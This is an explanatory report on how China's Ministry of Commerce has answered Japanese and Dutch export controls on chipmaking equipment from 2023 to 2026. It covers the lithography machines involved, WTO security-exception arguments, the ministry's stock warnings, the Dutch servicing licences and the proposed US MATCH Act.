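# How China's Ministry of Commerce has responded to Dutch and Japanese controls on chipmaking equipment

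## The equipment controls and the ministry that answers them

Chinese chipmakers depend on machines made by a few American, Japanese and Dutch companies. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of the most advanced of these machines to China, and during 2023 Japan and the Netherlands began to require export licences for some of theirs. China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM), which runs the country's trade policy and issues its export controls, has responded to Japan and the Netherlands with public statements, protests at meetings between ministers and warnings of countermeasures, meaning actions taken in response to another state's measure. Over the same period, China imposed its own export controls on several minerals. To judge whether those were retaliation, readers first need to know what the foreign controls cover and what the ministry's warnings mean.

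### The machines and their makers

A chip factory builds circuits on a silicon wafer one layer at a time. Deposition machines lay down thin films, lithography machines print a pattern on the wafer with light, and etching machines remove material along that pattern. Other tools clean and inspect the wafer between steps. The cycle repeats many times. A modern 7-nanometre logic chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, according to *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) by Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. The nanometre figure labels a generation of manufacturing technology, and lower numbers mean newer generations.

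No single country makes the full set of machines. American companies are the exclusive or dominant suppliers of several kinds of deposition, etching and process-control equipment, according to *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* (2023) from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank. The most important lithography companies are the Dutch company ASML and its Japanese rivals Nikon and Canon. Dutch and Japanese firms together held more than 99 percent of the 2019 world market in steppers and scanners, the machines that project the pattern onto the wafer. China has a lithography company, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, but CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* (2026) puts domestic lithography production at only about 1 percent of the country's needs.

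Lithography machines differ mainly in the wavelength of light they use, since shorter wavelengths print finer lines. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines work at 13.5 nanometres. Only ASML makes them, they cost $150 million to $400 million each, and the Dutch government has kept them out of China since 2019. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use longer wavelengths. The most advanced of these, immersion DUV machines, use 193-nanometre light and hold a layer of purified water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. "Dry" machines, which use the same light without the water, rank next, followed by an older type that dates from the late 1980s. Much of the dispute since 2023 concerns immersion DUV machines, which reached commercial use in the mid-2000s.

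Immersion DUV equipment still matters because a factory can expose the same layer two, three or four times to print finer features than one pass allows. This technique, multi-patterning, let the Chinese chipmaker SMIC sell 7-nanometre chips in 2022 without EUV machines. Fedasiuk and Torres cite estimates that SMIC's 5-nanometre process costs 40 to 50 percent more than that of its Taiwanese competitor TSMC, with as few as a fifth of the chips usable. Both argue for tighter controls, so their projections of Chinese output deserve some caution. The sales figures are less open to dispute. Chinese buyers took 70 percent of ASML's immersion DUV sales in 2024, and China supplied more than a third of the company's revenue that year. That share fell to 27 percent in 2025, by CSIS's count, but it is still a lot of revenue for the Dutch government to put at risk.

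### From October 2022 to January 2023

The United States acted before the Netherlands and Japan. On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls, announced new rules in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). The rules restricted sales of advanced computing chips and required licences for certain chipmaking equipment. They also required licences for anything bound for a Chinese factory that made logic chips of 16 or 14 nanometres or below with non-planar transistors, DRAM memory of 18 nanometres or less, or NAND flash memory of 128 layers or more, and restricted how American citizens and companies could support production at such factories.

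Washington had consulted its allies but acted alone, so if American firms left part of the Chinese market, Japanese and Dutch firms could develop products to fill the gap. CSIS estimated that China would need decades to replace the American machines by itself, but perhaps only a year or two with Japanese or Dutch help. The United States therefore wanted its allies to restrict their own advanced lithography machines and to promise not to fill the gap.

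Dutch and Japanese officials came to Washington for talks on 27 January 2023. The White House spokesman John Kirby thanked them for coming but declined to say whether there was a deal (Fortune, 2023). The three governments did reach one, but none of them published it. The New York Times' *Netherlands and Japan Said to Join U.S. in Curbing China’s Access* cited a person familiar with the terms as saying they included at least some restrictions on DUV machines. Some officials told CSIS that "understanding" was a better word than "deal" because details remained open. CSIS's sources confirmed both American aims, and its analysts inferred from the American thresholds that the restrictions probably covered immersion DUV machines but not older types.

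CSIS thought the three governments were keeping quiet in the hope that China would be less likely to retaliate. Their secrecy also left Beijing without a text to object to until Japan and the Netherlands published their own rules later in 2023. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* records that the United States widened its controls in October 2023 to cover more chips and more equipment.

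### Licences and servicing

A licence requirement restricts exports without banning them. The exporter applies to its government, naming the buyer and the intended use, and how much trade continues depends on how officials review the applications. Under the American rules of 2022, applications to supply Chinese-owned factories face a "presumption of denial", which in practice works as a ban, while officials judge applications for foreign-owned factories in China case by case. A government can switch between these standards without changing its list of controlled goods. CSIS pointed out that the Dutch might never publish such a change, so the published rules are an imperfect guide to how strict a country is.

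Controls on servicing (maintenance, repair, spare parts and software updates) affect the machines that Chinese factories already have, which controls on sales do not. Immersion DUV machines need specialised maintenance about every six months, according to the American Enterprise Institute, and ASML's own staff often do this on site. American firms may not repair restricted machines in China, and by 2024 Washington was pressing the Dutch and Japanese governments to impose the same restriction on ASML and the Japanese equipment maker Tokyo Electron, according to *China promises retaliation if Japan expands its chip export controls* (Leonard, Hawkins and Mochizuki, 2024), a Bloomberg report. The MATCH Act, a bill that members of the United States Congress introduced in April 2026, would press the allies on both sales and servicing.

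For Beijing, a servicing ban is arguably a more serious threat than a sales ban. A chipmaker can stockpile machines before a sales ban takes effect, as Chinese firms did, but it cannot have ASML's engineers do future maintenance in advance. CSIS judges that an abrupt cutoff of servicing would degrade output at CXMT and YMTC, China's two main memory-chip producers.

### Two ministries

Two Chinese ministries comment on these controls. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) drafts and carries out export control policy, issues import and export licences that touch on national security, negotiates trade agreements and represents China at the World Trade Organization, according to its *Mission*. According to *Main Responsibilities of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs*, the Foreign Ministry handles diplomacy at large, including treaties, arms control, embassies and the foreign press. On trade, it coordinates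 with other departments and advises the leadership.

When the Foreign Ministry objects to a chip control, it is giving China's diplomatic position. The Ministry of Commerce grants or refuses licences for Chinese exports, so its warnings carry more practical weight, though it does not control every trade measure. During the trade war with the United States, a committee under the Ministry of Finance announced the additional tariffs on American goods, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's Ministry of Commerce*.

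News reports often write "China" or "Beijing" for both the Ministry of Commerce and the Foreign Ministry. The Chinese comment in Fortune's account of the January 2023 talks came from a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, Wang Wenbin, who had said earlier that month that he hoped the countries concerned would "do the right thing". The headline of the September 2024 Bloomberg story has China promising retaliation against Japan. According to people familiar with the talks, "senior Chinese officials" made the threat in private meetings, but the story does not name their ministry. The only statement on the record was from the Foreign Ministry, which opposed efforts to draw other countries into a technology blockade. The story is decent evidence that somebody in the Chinese government made threats, but no evidence that the Ministry of Commerce did.

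### What the ministry's phrases commit it to

The Ministry of Commerce speaks in public through three main channels. It posts a spokesperson's answers to single questions on its website, holds regular press conferences, and publishes its own accounts of meetings between its minister or officials and their foreign counterparts. Commerce Minister Wang Wentao held talks with Japan's trade minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, on 26 May 2023. Three days later the ministry announced that Wang had called Japan's export controls a "wrongdoing", according to Reuters' *China urges Japan to halt export restrictions on chips*. In the same account, the ministry expressed willingness to work with Japan on trade. Such accounts show what the ministry wants the public to think it said, which may be milder or harsher than what it said in the meeting.

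The ministry's wording varies little from case to case. In September 2024 it was "dissatisfied" with a Dutch decision to widen lithography controls, as Xinhua's *China expresses dissatisfaction with Netherlands export control expansion* (2024) reported. When the Dutch tightened their rules again in January 2025, a spokesperson expressed "serious concerns" to the Netherlands and, in stronger terms, firmly opposed the abuse of export controls by "some countries", which were not named, according to Global Times' *China expresses serious concerns about Dutch government's chip-related export controls*. Both "dissatisfied" and "firmly opposes" record an objection without promising any action.

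Two other phrases concern future action. The ministry uses "reserves the right" to claim the freedom to act without committing to do so. It used the phrase about American tariffs in a February 2026 statement, reproduced in CTILS's *China opposes all forms of unilateral tariff measures*. "Will take necessary measures" sounds like a promise but is usually conditional. In remarks on American pressure over Russian oil, the MOFCOM spokesperson said China would act "should any party take actions that harm China's interests". At a regular press conference in December 2025, MOFCOM was asked what countermeasures Japan might face in a dispute over Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's remarks about Taiwan. It replied that China would firmly take necessary measures if Japan "persists in going down the wrong path". The ministry decides for itself whether the condition is met and what counts as a measure, so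 an outsider would struggle to show that it had broken its word.

The closest support for ranking these phrases by severity comes from *China's Forbearance Has Limits* (Godwin and Miller, 2013), a study for the American National Defense University of how China signalled before it used military force, or considered using it. Godwin and Miller found that a Foreign Ministry statement outranks a remark by that ministry's spokesperson, and a statement in the name of the government outranks both. The threats escalate roughly from "playing with fire" to "if we are attacked, we will certainly counterattack". But their cases are border wars and Taiwan crises, and their list contains none of the Ministry of Commerce's stock trade phrases, so their ranking of phrases does not apply here. Their attention to who is speaking probably does, since a minister addressing a counterpart matters more than a spokesperson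 answering a question.

The ministry's own usage is also evidence against reading its verbs as a ladder of escalation. In 2026 a MOFCOM spokesperson said the ministry "firmly opposes" new American trade restrictions and, in the same statement, announced countermeasures, including tighter controls on exports of drones and drone components to the United States. The ministry had used the same verb toward the Netherlands in January 2025 without announcing any measure. Only the 2026 statement named an action against a specific country, which is more useful to look for than the strength of the verb.

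### The legal powers behind a countermeasure

The main powers come from the Export Control Law, which the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress passed in 2020. It lets the authorities require licences for listed goods, impose temporary controls on unlisted ones for up to two years, and ban exports to a particular country. Article 48 allows China to take countermeasures against a country that endangers its security or interests by "abusing export control measures", much the same complaint that the spokesperson made in January 2025. Since December 2024, the *Regulation of the People's Republic of China on Export Controls* (2024), issued by the State Council, China's cabinet, has put the ministry in charge of dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. The ministry has 45 working days to decide on a licence, but time spent consulting experts or checking the buyer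 doesn't count, so it can slow a trade without announcing anything. Temporary controls and outright bans need the State Council's approval.

Newer laws apply to individual companies. A revised Foreign Trade Law, in force since March 2026, allows the ministry to cut off foreign firms that "discontinue normal transactions" with Chinese ones, according to Covington's *China Amends Foreign Trade Law to Expand Countermeasure Toolkit* (2026). Read literally, that could include an equipment maker that stops deliveries because its government told it to. In April 2026 the State Council added two sets of regulations, one on supply-chain security and one on foreign laws meant to apply to conduct in China, according to Baker McKenzie's *China Introduces New State Council Decrees on Supply Chain Security*.

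The most important distinction for the question of retaliation is between Article 48 of the Export Control Law and the rest of the law. Article 48 allows countermeasures only in response to a foreign offence, whereas the ministry can impose an ordinary licence requirement if it finds that national security or non-proliferation calls for one. It can therefore impose a licence requirement during a dispute without mentioning the dispute.

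## Japan: protests over the equipment lists, 2023 to 2025

Japan announced a draft list of controlled chipmaking equipment on 31 March 2023, two months after the talks in Washington and while the Dutch government was still preparing its own order. Over the next two years, China's Ministry of Commerce issued at least five statements against Japanese controls and its minister protested to his Japanese counterpart in person, but Japan continued to add to the list.

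### The 23 items

Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) issued the final rules on 23 May 2023, and they took effect on 23 July. Exporters now need a licence for 23 kinds of equipment in six categories. *Export controls on items for the manufacturing of semiconductors* (2024), an entry in the International Energy Agency's policy database, lists eleven for deposition, four for lithography, three for etching, three for cleaning, one for annealing (heat treatment) and one for inspection. The list therefore covers far more of the production line than lithography, and affects companies such as Tokyo Electron as well as Nikon and Canon.

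The rules do not name China. They apply regardless of destination, as CSIS pointed out in *Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* when it published a translation, although much of the press assumed that China was the target. Japan says the purpose is international peace and security and denies aiming at any particular country. Deloitte's *Japan Enacts New Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment and Technology* (2023) agrees that the controls are not specific to one country, but adds that Japan made them after discussions with the United States and the Netherlands about further restricting exports to China. Japan's position accurately describes the text but doesn't explain much about the motive. When the controls took effect in July, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson said they were aimed directly at China, according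 to Caixin's *China ‘Dissatisfied’ With Japan’s Chip Equipment Export Restrictions* (2023).

### The statement of 23 May 2023

The Ministry of Commerce had already responded to the draft on 4 April, when it said it was seriously concerned and called on Japan to correct its wrongdoing, according to Asia News Network's *China concerned about Japan’s planned export restrictions* (2023). It issued a longer statement on the day Japan released the final rules, which Xinhua's *China opposes Japan's export control measures for semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023) reported.

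The ministry first called the rules an abuse of export control measures. Article 48 of China's Export Control Law allows countermeasures against such abuse, but in Xinhua's account the ministry did not invoke it. The ministry also did not explain what makes a licence requirement abusive, which matters because China requires export licences too. Without that explanation, the charge adds little to the ministry's next claim, that Japan had seriously departed from international trade rules.

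The ministry also said the controls would seriously damage companies in both countries. This is plausible for Japanese companies. China was the largest export market for Japanese equipment makers, according to Asia News Network's *China blasts Japan over export curbs on 23 types of chipmaking technology* (2023). But the ministry gave no figures for the damage or for the "shock waves" it predicted in global supply chains, and both would depend on how many licences METI refused.

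The ministry said that Chinese companies had submitted comments during Japan's public consultation and that some Japanese groups had voiced concerns about "future uncertainties", citing this as evidence that industry was on its side. Concern about uncertainty is not the same as opposition to the controls, although Global Times later reported that Japanese companies had expressed "opposition and concerns". The ministry complained that Japan had disregarded these views. The draft and final lists both had 23 items, which is consistent with that complaint, but METI could have adjusted the technical thresholds without changing the number of items.

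The warning came last: China "reserves the right to take measures". The ministry named no measure and set no deadline.

### Did Japan break trade rules?

The ministry did not say which rules it meant. It most likely meant Articles I and XI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main World Trade Organization (WTO) treaty on goods. Article I requires a member to treat all other members alike, and Article XI prohibits quantitative restrictions on imports and exports. China cited both articles when it challenged the American chip controls in December 2022.

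Japan's wording helps its case under Article I because the licence requirement is the same for every destination. Its case would be weaker if METI routinely approved sales to Taiwan and refused the same machines to China. On Article XI, Japan would probably need the security exception in Article XXI, which lets a member take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. The action must also relate to nuclear materials, relate to arms and other goods that directly or indirectly supply a military establishment, or be taken in time of war or "other emergency in international relations".

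The United States argues that a country can decide for itself whether the WTO's security exception applies. WTO panels, which hear disputes first, have rejected this. In a 2019 case between Ukraine and Russia, a panel held that a country has discretion over what it considers necessary, but that panels can check whether an emergency exists. METI's *Security Exceptions*, a commentary on these rulings, notes that no panel decision supports the American view and says that preventing abuse of the exception is important. Japan would therefore find it hard to argue before a panel that it alone can decide whether the exception applies.

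Japan would find it hard to show an emergency. In a 2022 ruling on how the United States labels goods from Hong Kong, a panel described an emergency as a breakdown, or near-breakdown, in relations between states. It found that the situation fell short of this, partly because trade between the two sides had continued much as before. Japan and China were also trading heavily in 2023, and their ministers were still meeting. The military-supply heading looks more promising for Japan, since advanced chips go into weapons and the text covers indirect supply. But none of the four recent rulings that METI discusses was decided under that heading, so it is unclear how broadly "indirectly" applies.

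Japan would also have had to accept the result of a WTO case. The WTO's Appellate Body has not functioned since the end of 2019, and the United States has blocked rulings against it by filing appeals that the body cannot hear. Japan, China and the European Union have joined an interim arrangement that replaces such appeals with binding arbitration. The trade lawyer Yoshinori Abe argues in *Security Exception Clauses in Post-Globalization* (2024) that a panel defeat over export controls would therefore leave Japan or the EU in a difficult legal position.

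The ministry's legal claim is therefore reasonable but untested. China sued only the United States, which is rather odd because it had a better chance of an enforceable ruling against Japan.

### What China did at the WTO in April 2023

Chinese representatives at the WTO requested a review of the reported agreement between the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. The state-run Global Times' *Commerce minister urges Japan to stop abusing semiconductor export controls* (2023) was referring to this request, which was not a lawsuit, when it said that China "filed a lawsuit against Japan" in April 2023.

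A WTO dispute begins when one member formally requests consultations with another. If the consultations fail, the complainant can ask for a panel, which issues a ruling. China requested consultations with the United States in December 2022, Semafor reported in *China files WTO case against US over chip export controls* (Moon, 2022), but had not requested a panel in that case by the time Abe wrote.

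At a meeting in Geneva on 3 and 4 April 2023, China instead raised a "trade concern" in the Council for Trade in Goods, a committee of all WTO members. A member that raises a trade concern questions other members, who can answer as they like, and no one rules on who is right. The Washington Tariff & Trade Letter, a trade newsletter, lists the agreement among the new concerns China raised. The WTO's news item, reproduced in Mercojuris' *OMC*, counts 41 trade concerns at the meeting, on products that included semiconductor chips, pulses and air conditioners.

 

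Unnamed trade envoys, Chinese state television and an "authoritative source" gave largely consistent accounts of the exchange. China asked whether the agreement existed and, if so, whether the three countries should notify the WTO of it so that members could review it. It suggested that they were keeping the terms secret because they knew the agreement might violate WTO rules. CSIS supposed that the three governments hoped secrecy would make China less likely to retaliate, but it also gave China grounds to complain about transparency.

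The fullest report of the replies is by Kanth (2023), in *Trade*, for the advocacy group Third World Network. The United States said the council was the wrong place to discuss national security. Japan said it had long run strict export controls under its Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act, in line with WTO agreements and to support international peace and security. The EU, which speaks for the Netherlands on trade, said the Dutch measure announced on 8 March fell under EU dual-use rules, which let member states add national controls for security reasons. According to Feng (2023), in *China Insists US, Japan, Netherlands Clarify if They Have Reached Chip Export*, the EU also said the Dutch procedure was still under way and a ministerial order would follow before the summer. In these accounts, nobody confirmed or denied that there was an agreement.

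China returned to the subject in the same council on 6 and 7 July, asking why the three countries had introduced controls on the same sector within such a short time. Japan and the EU again said that their measures complied with WTO rules, the Washington Tariff & Trade Letter reported. They were also among seven members that questioned China's new controls on gallium and germanium at the meeting. Those controls may help explain why China never sued Japan, since a narrow reading of the security exception would also have limited China. No Chinese official is on record as giving that reason.

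There was no other Chinese case that Global Times could have meant. The Legal 500 (2023), a guide to trade law, lists only one dispute with Japan as respondent, which South Korea brought and then withdrew on 23 March 2023.

### The Detroit meeting

Wang Wentao met Nishimura, the head of METI, on 26 May 2023, three days after Japan issued the final list. They were both in Detroit for a meeting of Asia-Pacific trade ministers. Wang lodged a "solemn representation", a formal diplomatic protest, according to Cyril Ip's South China Morning Post article *On Apec sidelines, China’s commerce minister Wang Wentao condemns semiconductor controls*. He said Japan had ignored China's strong opposition and the views of industry, and that China was "strongly dissatisfied".

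Besides protesting against the chip controls, Wang accused the G7 group of wealthy democracies of "smearing and attacking" China. Japan had just hosted a G7 summit, whose joint statement criticised China over Taiwan and other issues. Wang then offered cooperation in key areas of trade and a "fair, transparent and predictable business environment". Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Commerce Minister*, which drew on the ministry's published account, reported no threat of countermeasures. Although the setting was more formal than a spokesperson's statement, the message was arguably softer than the one three days earlier.

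Japan's account of the meeting did not mention chip controls. METI (2023) reported that Nishimura asked China to release a detained Japanese worker, end its restrictions on Japanese food and stop favouring domestic products. BusinessMirror, a Philippine newspaper, identified the worker as an Astellas Pharma employee whom China had detained in March. The two accounts don't contradict each other, since each government published its own complaints. METI also reported that the ministers agreed to meet regularly.

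They met again in San Francisco that November and agreed to set up a Japan-China Export Control Dialogue between their ministries. By then Nishimura had complaints too, and he strongly requested the "appropriate operation" of China's own export controls, according to METI (2023). The dialogue gave both sides a regular place to raise objections, but METI announced no change to the 23 items.

### The statements of 2024 and 2025

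On 29 April 2024, the ministry expressed "grave concerns" about Japan's next plan, which proposed export controls on items in "the semiconductor and other fields", according to Xinhua's *China expresses grave concerns over Japan's planned export controls* (2024). The ministry also accused "a few countries", which could include the United States as well as Japan, of stretching the concept of national security.

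By January 2025 Japan was consulting the public on another 21 items, including advanced semiconductor and quantum computing equipment, according to a news report in the trade database Market Access Map. On 31 January China's commerce ministry urged Japan to listen to the "rational voices" of industry, according to Xinhua's *China, Japan 'should jointly maintain stability of global supply chains'* (2025). The ministry now said a few countries were abusing export controls "to suppress China's semiconductor and other industries".

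Japan announced the final measure nine weeks later, on 3 April. It covered more than ten semiconductor-related items, including some chip-testing equipment, annealing machines, photomasks (the plates that carry the circuit pattern for lithography) and tools that reduce errors on lithography machines. Bloomberg's *China Vows to Respond to Japan's Chips Export Controls* (2025) reported that it would take effect on 28 May. The ministry responded on the day of the announcement with what Xinhua's *China voices opposition to Japan's semiconductor export controls* (2025) called "firm opposition".

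| Date of statement | Japanese measure | Ministry's position | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 May 2023 | Final list of 23 items | Firmly opposes | Reserves the right to take measures |
| 29 April 2024 | Plan for semiconductor and other items | Grave concerns | Will take necessary measures |
| 31 January 2025 | Plan for 21 items | Urges Japan to rectify its actions | Reserves the right to take necessary measures |
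| 3 April 2025 | Final controls on more than ten semiconductor-related items | Firm opposition | Will take necessary measures |

The warnings went from "reserves the right" to the stronger "will take" in 2024, back to "reserves the right" in January 2025 and to "will take" again in April. The stage of the Japanese measure doesn't explain these changes, because each phrase appears once for a plan and once for a final rule. The ministry's stated position followed the stage more closely. It expressed concern about the drafts of 2023 and 2024 and firm opposition to the final rules of 2023 and 2025. With so few statements this could be chance, but it suggests that the ministry says "firmly opposes" more because a Japanese rule is final than because China is angrier. Public wording may also be a poor guide to private pressure, given the threats that Bloomberg reported in September 2024.

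The protests do not appear to have changed any Japanese measure. The 2023 list took effect on schedule with all 23 items, and Japan extended its controls in 2025. The drop from 21 planned items to "more than ten" is not clear evidence of a concession, because the larger figure included quantum computing equipment and the smaller one counted only semiconductor-related items. Japan could still have made concessions through licence approvals, which the published rules do not show.

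The ministry announced no countermeasure in any of the four statements. When it restricted dual-use exports to Japanese companies and other bodies in 2026, it gave Japan's "remilitarization" as the reason, not chipmaking equipment (MOFCOM, 2026).

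## The Netherlands: lithography, servicing and ministerial talks, 2023 to 2026

The Dutch controls cover fewer kinds of equipment than Japan's, but they apply to the machines China would find hardest to replace. The Ministry of Commerce complained about them in milder terms than it used toward Japan and mostly blamed the United States. By late 2026 the Dutch government was opposing an American bill that would tighten the controls much further.

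### The order of 2023

The Dutch government announced on 8 March 2023 that it would control exports of some chipmaking equipment. It published the rules on 30 June, and they took effect on 1 September. From then on, ASML needed a Dutch licence to export the NXT:2000i and every later immersion DUV model, according to ASML (2024). Two older immersion models, the 1970i and 1980i, stayed outside the Dutch rules for another year.

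The ministry responded on 1 July, the day after publication. It said China was dissatisfied that the Dutch had restricted the equipment despite frequent communication between the two governments, according to Xinhua's *China urges Netherlands not to abuse export control* (2023). It then said the United States had abused export controls "to safeguard its global hegemony", sacrificed its allies' interests, and "coerced and wooed other countries" to hold back China's chip industry. The ministry said it "firmly opposes" this conduct. It asked the Dutch to respect market principles and "the spirit of the contract", and to avoid measures that would hinder normal cooperation between the two chip industries.

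The ministry had warned of possible measures in response to Japan's final list a few weeks earlier, but in Xinhua's account it gave the Dutch no such warning. Both rules were final, so their stage cannot explain why the ministry's wording differed between the two countries, even if it explains the changes in its wording on Japan. A more likely reason, though this is a guess, is that China depends on ASML more than on any Japanese supplier and had more to lose from a quarrel.

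The charge of coercion has some basis, since Washington had spent months asking for these controls. But it is hard to reconcile with the ministry's later request that the Dutch protect normal trade, which would have had little point if they had no choice. The ministry evidently thought they had some room to decide, and the licensing system did give them some.

### Contracts and the March 2024 meeting

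Shortly before the end of 2023, the Dutch government revoked part of ASML's licence to ship its NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i machines that year. According to ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024), the decision affected a small number of customers in China, and the company expected no material effect on its 2023 results.

Wang Wentao discussed lithography with the visiting Dutch trade minister, Geoffrey van Leeuwen, on 27 March 2024. According to the ministry's account, *Minister Wang Wentao met with Dutch Trade Minister Geoffrey van Leeuwen*, Wang called the Netherlands a reliable partner. He hoped it would "uphold the spirit of contract", support Dutch companies in meeting their contractual obligations, and ensure normal trade in lithography machines. The account contains no threat and no accusation like the one of "wrongdoing" that Wang had made against Japan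 in Detroit.

The appeal to the "spirit of contract" is weak as a legal argument, because a Chinese chipmaker's order binds ASML but not the Dutch state, and sellers of controlled goods usually make delivery conditional on an export licence. It is stronger as a commercial complaint, because the government had just stopped shipments it had earlier approved. The ministry's account did not link the complaint to the revoked licence, but the revocation is the obvious example of what Wang was objecting to.

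According to the ministry, Van Leeuwen replied that Dutch export controls do not target any country and that the government bases its decisions on an independent assessment. On paper, the controls do cover every destination outside the EU, but as with Japan's similar defence, this explains little about the motive.

The evidence for his second point, which answers the charge of coercion, is mixed. In *Dutch set to comply with US demands on China exports*, a Reuters analysis published eleven days after the meeting, Sterling (2024) described American demands as a diplomatic headache for the Dutch and saw signs that they would keep aligning with Washington. Sterling also found the government reluctant to make the blanket decision on servicing that Washington wanted. The Dutch probably did make their own assessment, but American pressure strongly influenced its timing and subject.

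### The 1970i and 1980i, September 2024

On 6 September 2024 Reinette Klever, who had succeeded van Leeuwen, announced that two more types of immersion DUV equipment, the 1970i and 1980i, would need a Dutch licence from the next day. In the Dutch government's *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024), she argued that buyers can combine these machines with technology from other countries to make advanced chips. Because such chips can play a key role in advanced weapons, she said, uncontrolled exports affect Dutch security. The government said it would assess applications case by case and that the measure was "not an export ban".

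Under its October 2023 rules, the United States already restricted ASML's 1970i and 1980i machines when they were bound for a limited number of advanced chip factories. It claimed authority over the Dutch machines because they contained American parts. American export rules normally ignore a foreign product with only a small share of American content, but the United States lowered the permitted share to zero for these machines when they were bound for advanced chip production. It made an exception for machines that the exporting country had put on its own control list, so once the Dutch listed both models, ASML had to seek licences from The Hague instead of Washington.

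Only part of the licensing moved to The Hague, which already handled licences for the newer models. Other American restrictions, such as those on support from American citizens, stayed in place. ASML called the step a technical change and expected no effect on its finances.

The American restriction applied to certain advanced factories, while the Dutch one applies to any buyer outside the EU. A Chinese factory making older kinds of chips therefore now needed Dutch approval for a machine that the American rule had not restricted. For advanced factories, Dutch officials promised to judge each case individually, which in principle is better for the buyer than an American presumption of denial.

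The ministry objected on 8 September in almost the same terms as in 2023. Xinhua reported that it was dissatisfied with the Dutch, firmly opposed American coercion of "certain countries", and again asked the Netherlands to respect the spirit of contract. As in 2023, it did not warn of countermeasures. Van Gerven (2024), in *China condemns Dutch move to copy US export rules*, interpreted the objection as being to Dutch alignment with rules that the United States already enforced. That interpretation is fair but incomplete. The ministry did not acknowledge that the decisions had moved to a government it had called a reliable partner, and it answered Klever's argument about weapons only by accusing the United States of stretching the concept of national security.

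### What the Dutch decided on servicing

The September extension also affected machines that Chinese factories already owned. On 29 August 2024, *ASML faces more restrictions in China as Dutch government gives in* (van Gerven, 2024), an article in the trade publication Bits&Chips, had reported, citing Bloomberg's anonymous sources, that ASML's licences to maintain its best immersion machines in China and supply parts for them would expire at the end of the year. The Dutch government would allegedly not renew them.

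The Dutch Foreign Ministry gave a narrower account on 10 September, telling Reuters that ASML needed a licence to provide spare parts and software updates for machines in China that now fell under the controls, including the 1970i and 1980i. It also indicated that it was not planning more servicing restrictions, according to *ASML needs licence to service some equipment in China, Dutch government says*, a Reuters story republished by AJOT.

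The Netherlands therefore chose to require licences for servicing rather than ban it. Bloomberg's report could still have been partly right, since the Dutch could have let some licences lapse without announcing it, but there was no general cutoff. In November 2026 more than 300 ASML systems were operating in China, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), and Dutch ministers were campaigning against a US bill partly because it would stop ASML from servicing those systems. It is unclear how many licence applications the Dutch have refused.

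No known Ministry of Commerce statement directly addresses the servicing of ASML's machines. The ministry did not mention it in July 2023 or September 2024, or in its account of Wang's meeting with van Leeuwen. Its calls for "normal cooperation" and for Dutch companies to meet their obligations could be read as covering maintenance contracts. The silence is surprising, given how much Chinese factories depend on ASML's engineers. IO+ reports that the memory-chip makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, but that output quality at Chinese factories would start to degrade within 12 to 18 months without ASML's maintenance. The ministry may have seen no reason to protest against a ban that the Dutch had not imposed, or it may not have wanted to draw attention to this dependence.

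### What the MATCH Act would require

The MATCH Act, the American bill of April 2026, would replace this Dutch discretion with a fixed standard. The original House text, the US House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), would give American officials 60 days after enactment to list the equipment and factories concerned, while they pressed allied governments to adopt matching controls. By day 150, they would have to certify that every allied supplier country had adopted such controls, or name those that had not. They could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally was taking concrete steps.

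If any ally missed the deadline, the United States would impose the controls itself. The bill covers foreign machines with any American content, or with chips presumed to come from American technology, which probably means every modern lithography machine. It applies to all immersion DUV machines, whatever their performance. Officials would have to refuse all exports to China except those to existing factories that foreign companies own and run. The Dutch could keep licensing the 1970i and 1980i themselves only if they refused nearly all sales to China, so the bill would largely undo the September 2024 arrangement.

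The original text would also require a licence for any servicing at the listed Chinese factories and direct officials to deny it. It defines servicing to include training and remote troubleshooting. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, warned that a full servicing ban could cut revenue by 14 to 15 percent, IO+ reported. That looks high for servicing alone, because ASML expects only about 20 percent of its 2026 sales to come from China. The estimate may include lost machine sales.

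The 150-day deadline is not settled. The US House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), a version of the bill rewritten for the 22 April committee meeting, allows 240 days plus a possible 60. It still requires a licence for servicing but no longer orders officials to refuse one. The US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), a June proposal to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, keeps both changes. The US Congress text of the Senate version has 150 days, the figure news reports were still using in November.

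Japan faces the same demands. The negotiations would mainly involve the Netherlands and Japan because they are home to ASML and Tokyo Electron, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*. The original text lists cryogenic etching equipment and several deposition tools as well as immersion lithography machines, which Nikon also makes, so it would affect more of Japan's industry than just lithography.

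Japan could comply and still come under the American servicing rule. In the original text, the export controls apply only to countries that miss the deadline, but the servicing rule applies to all suppliers unless every allied country qualifies. American officials could then exempt Japan but would not have to.

### The ministry's answer and the July 2026 meeting

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 22 April, and the Ministry of Commerce responded three days later. It said China would take "all necessary measures" to protect its companies, and that the legislation, if enacted, would seriously undermine the international trade order and disrupt chip supply chains. *China vows to protect Chinese companies against US export control bills*, a China Daily report (Zhong, 2026), mentions no specific countermeasure and no message to the Netherlands or Japan. The ministry had not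 made such a threat over the Dutch controls of 2023 and 2024, but it did so over an American bill about Dutch machines.

If the bill passes, ASML could face conflicting American and Chinese legal demands. IO+ notes that stopping service to comply with American orders would expose the company to China's blocking rules, which are meant to deter firms from obeying certain foreign laws. China could act against ASML under those rules without a new export control.

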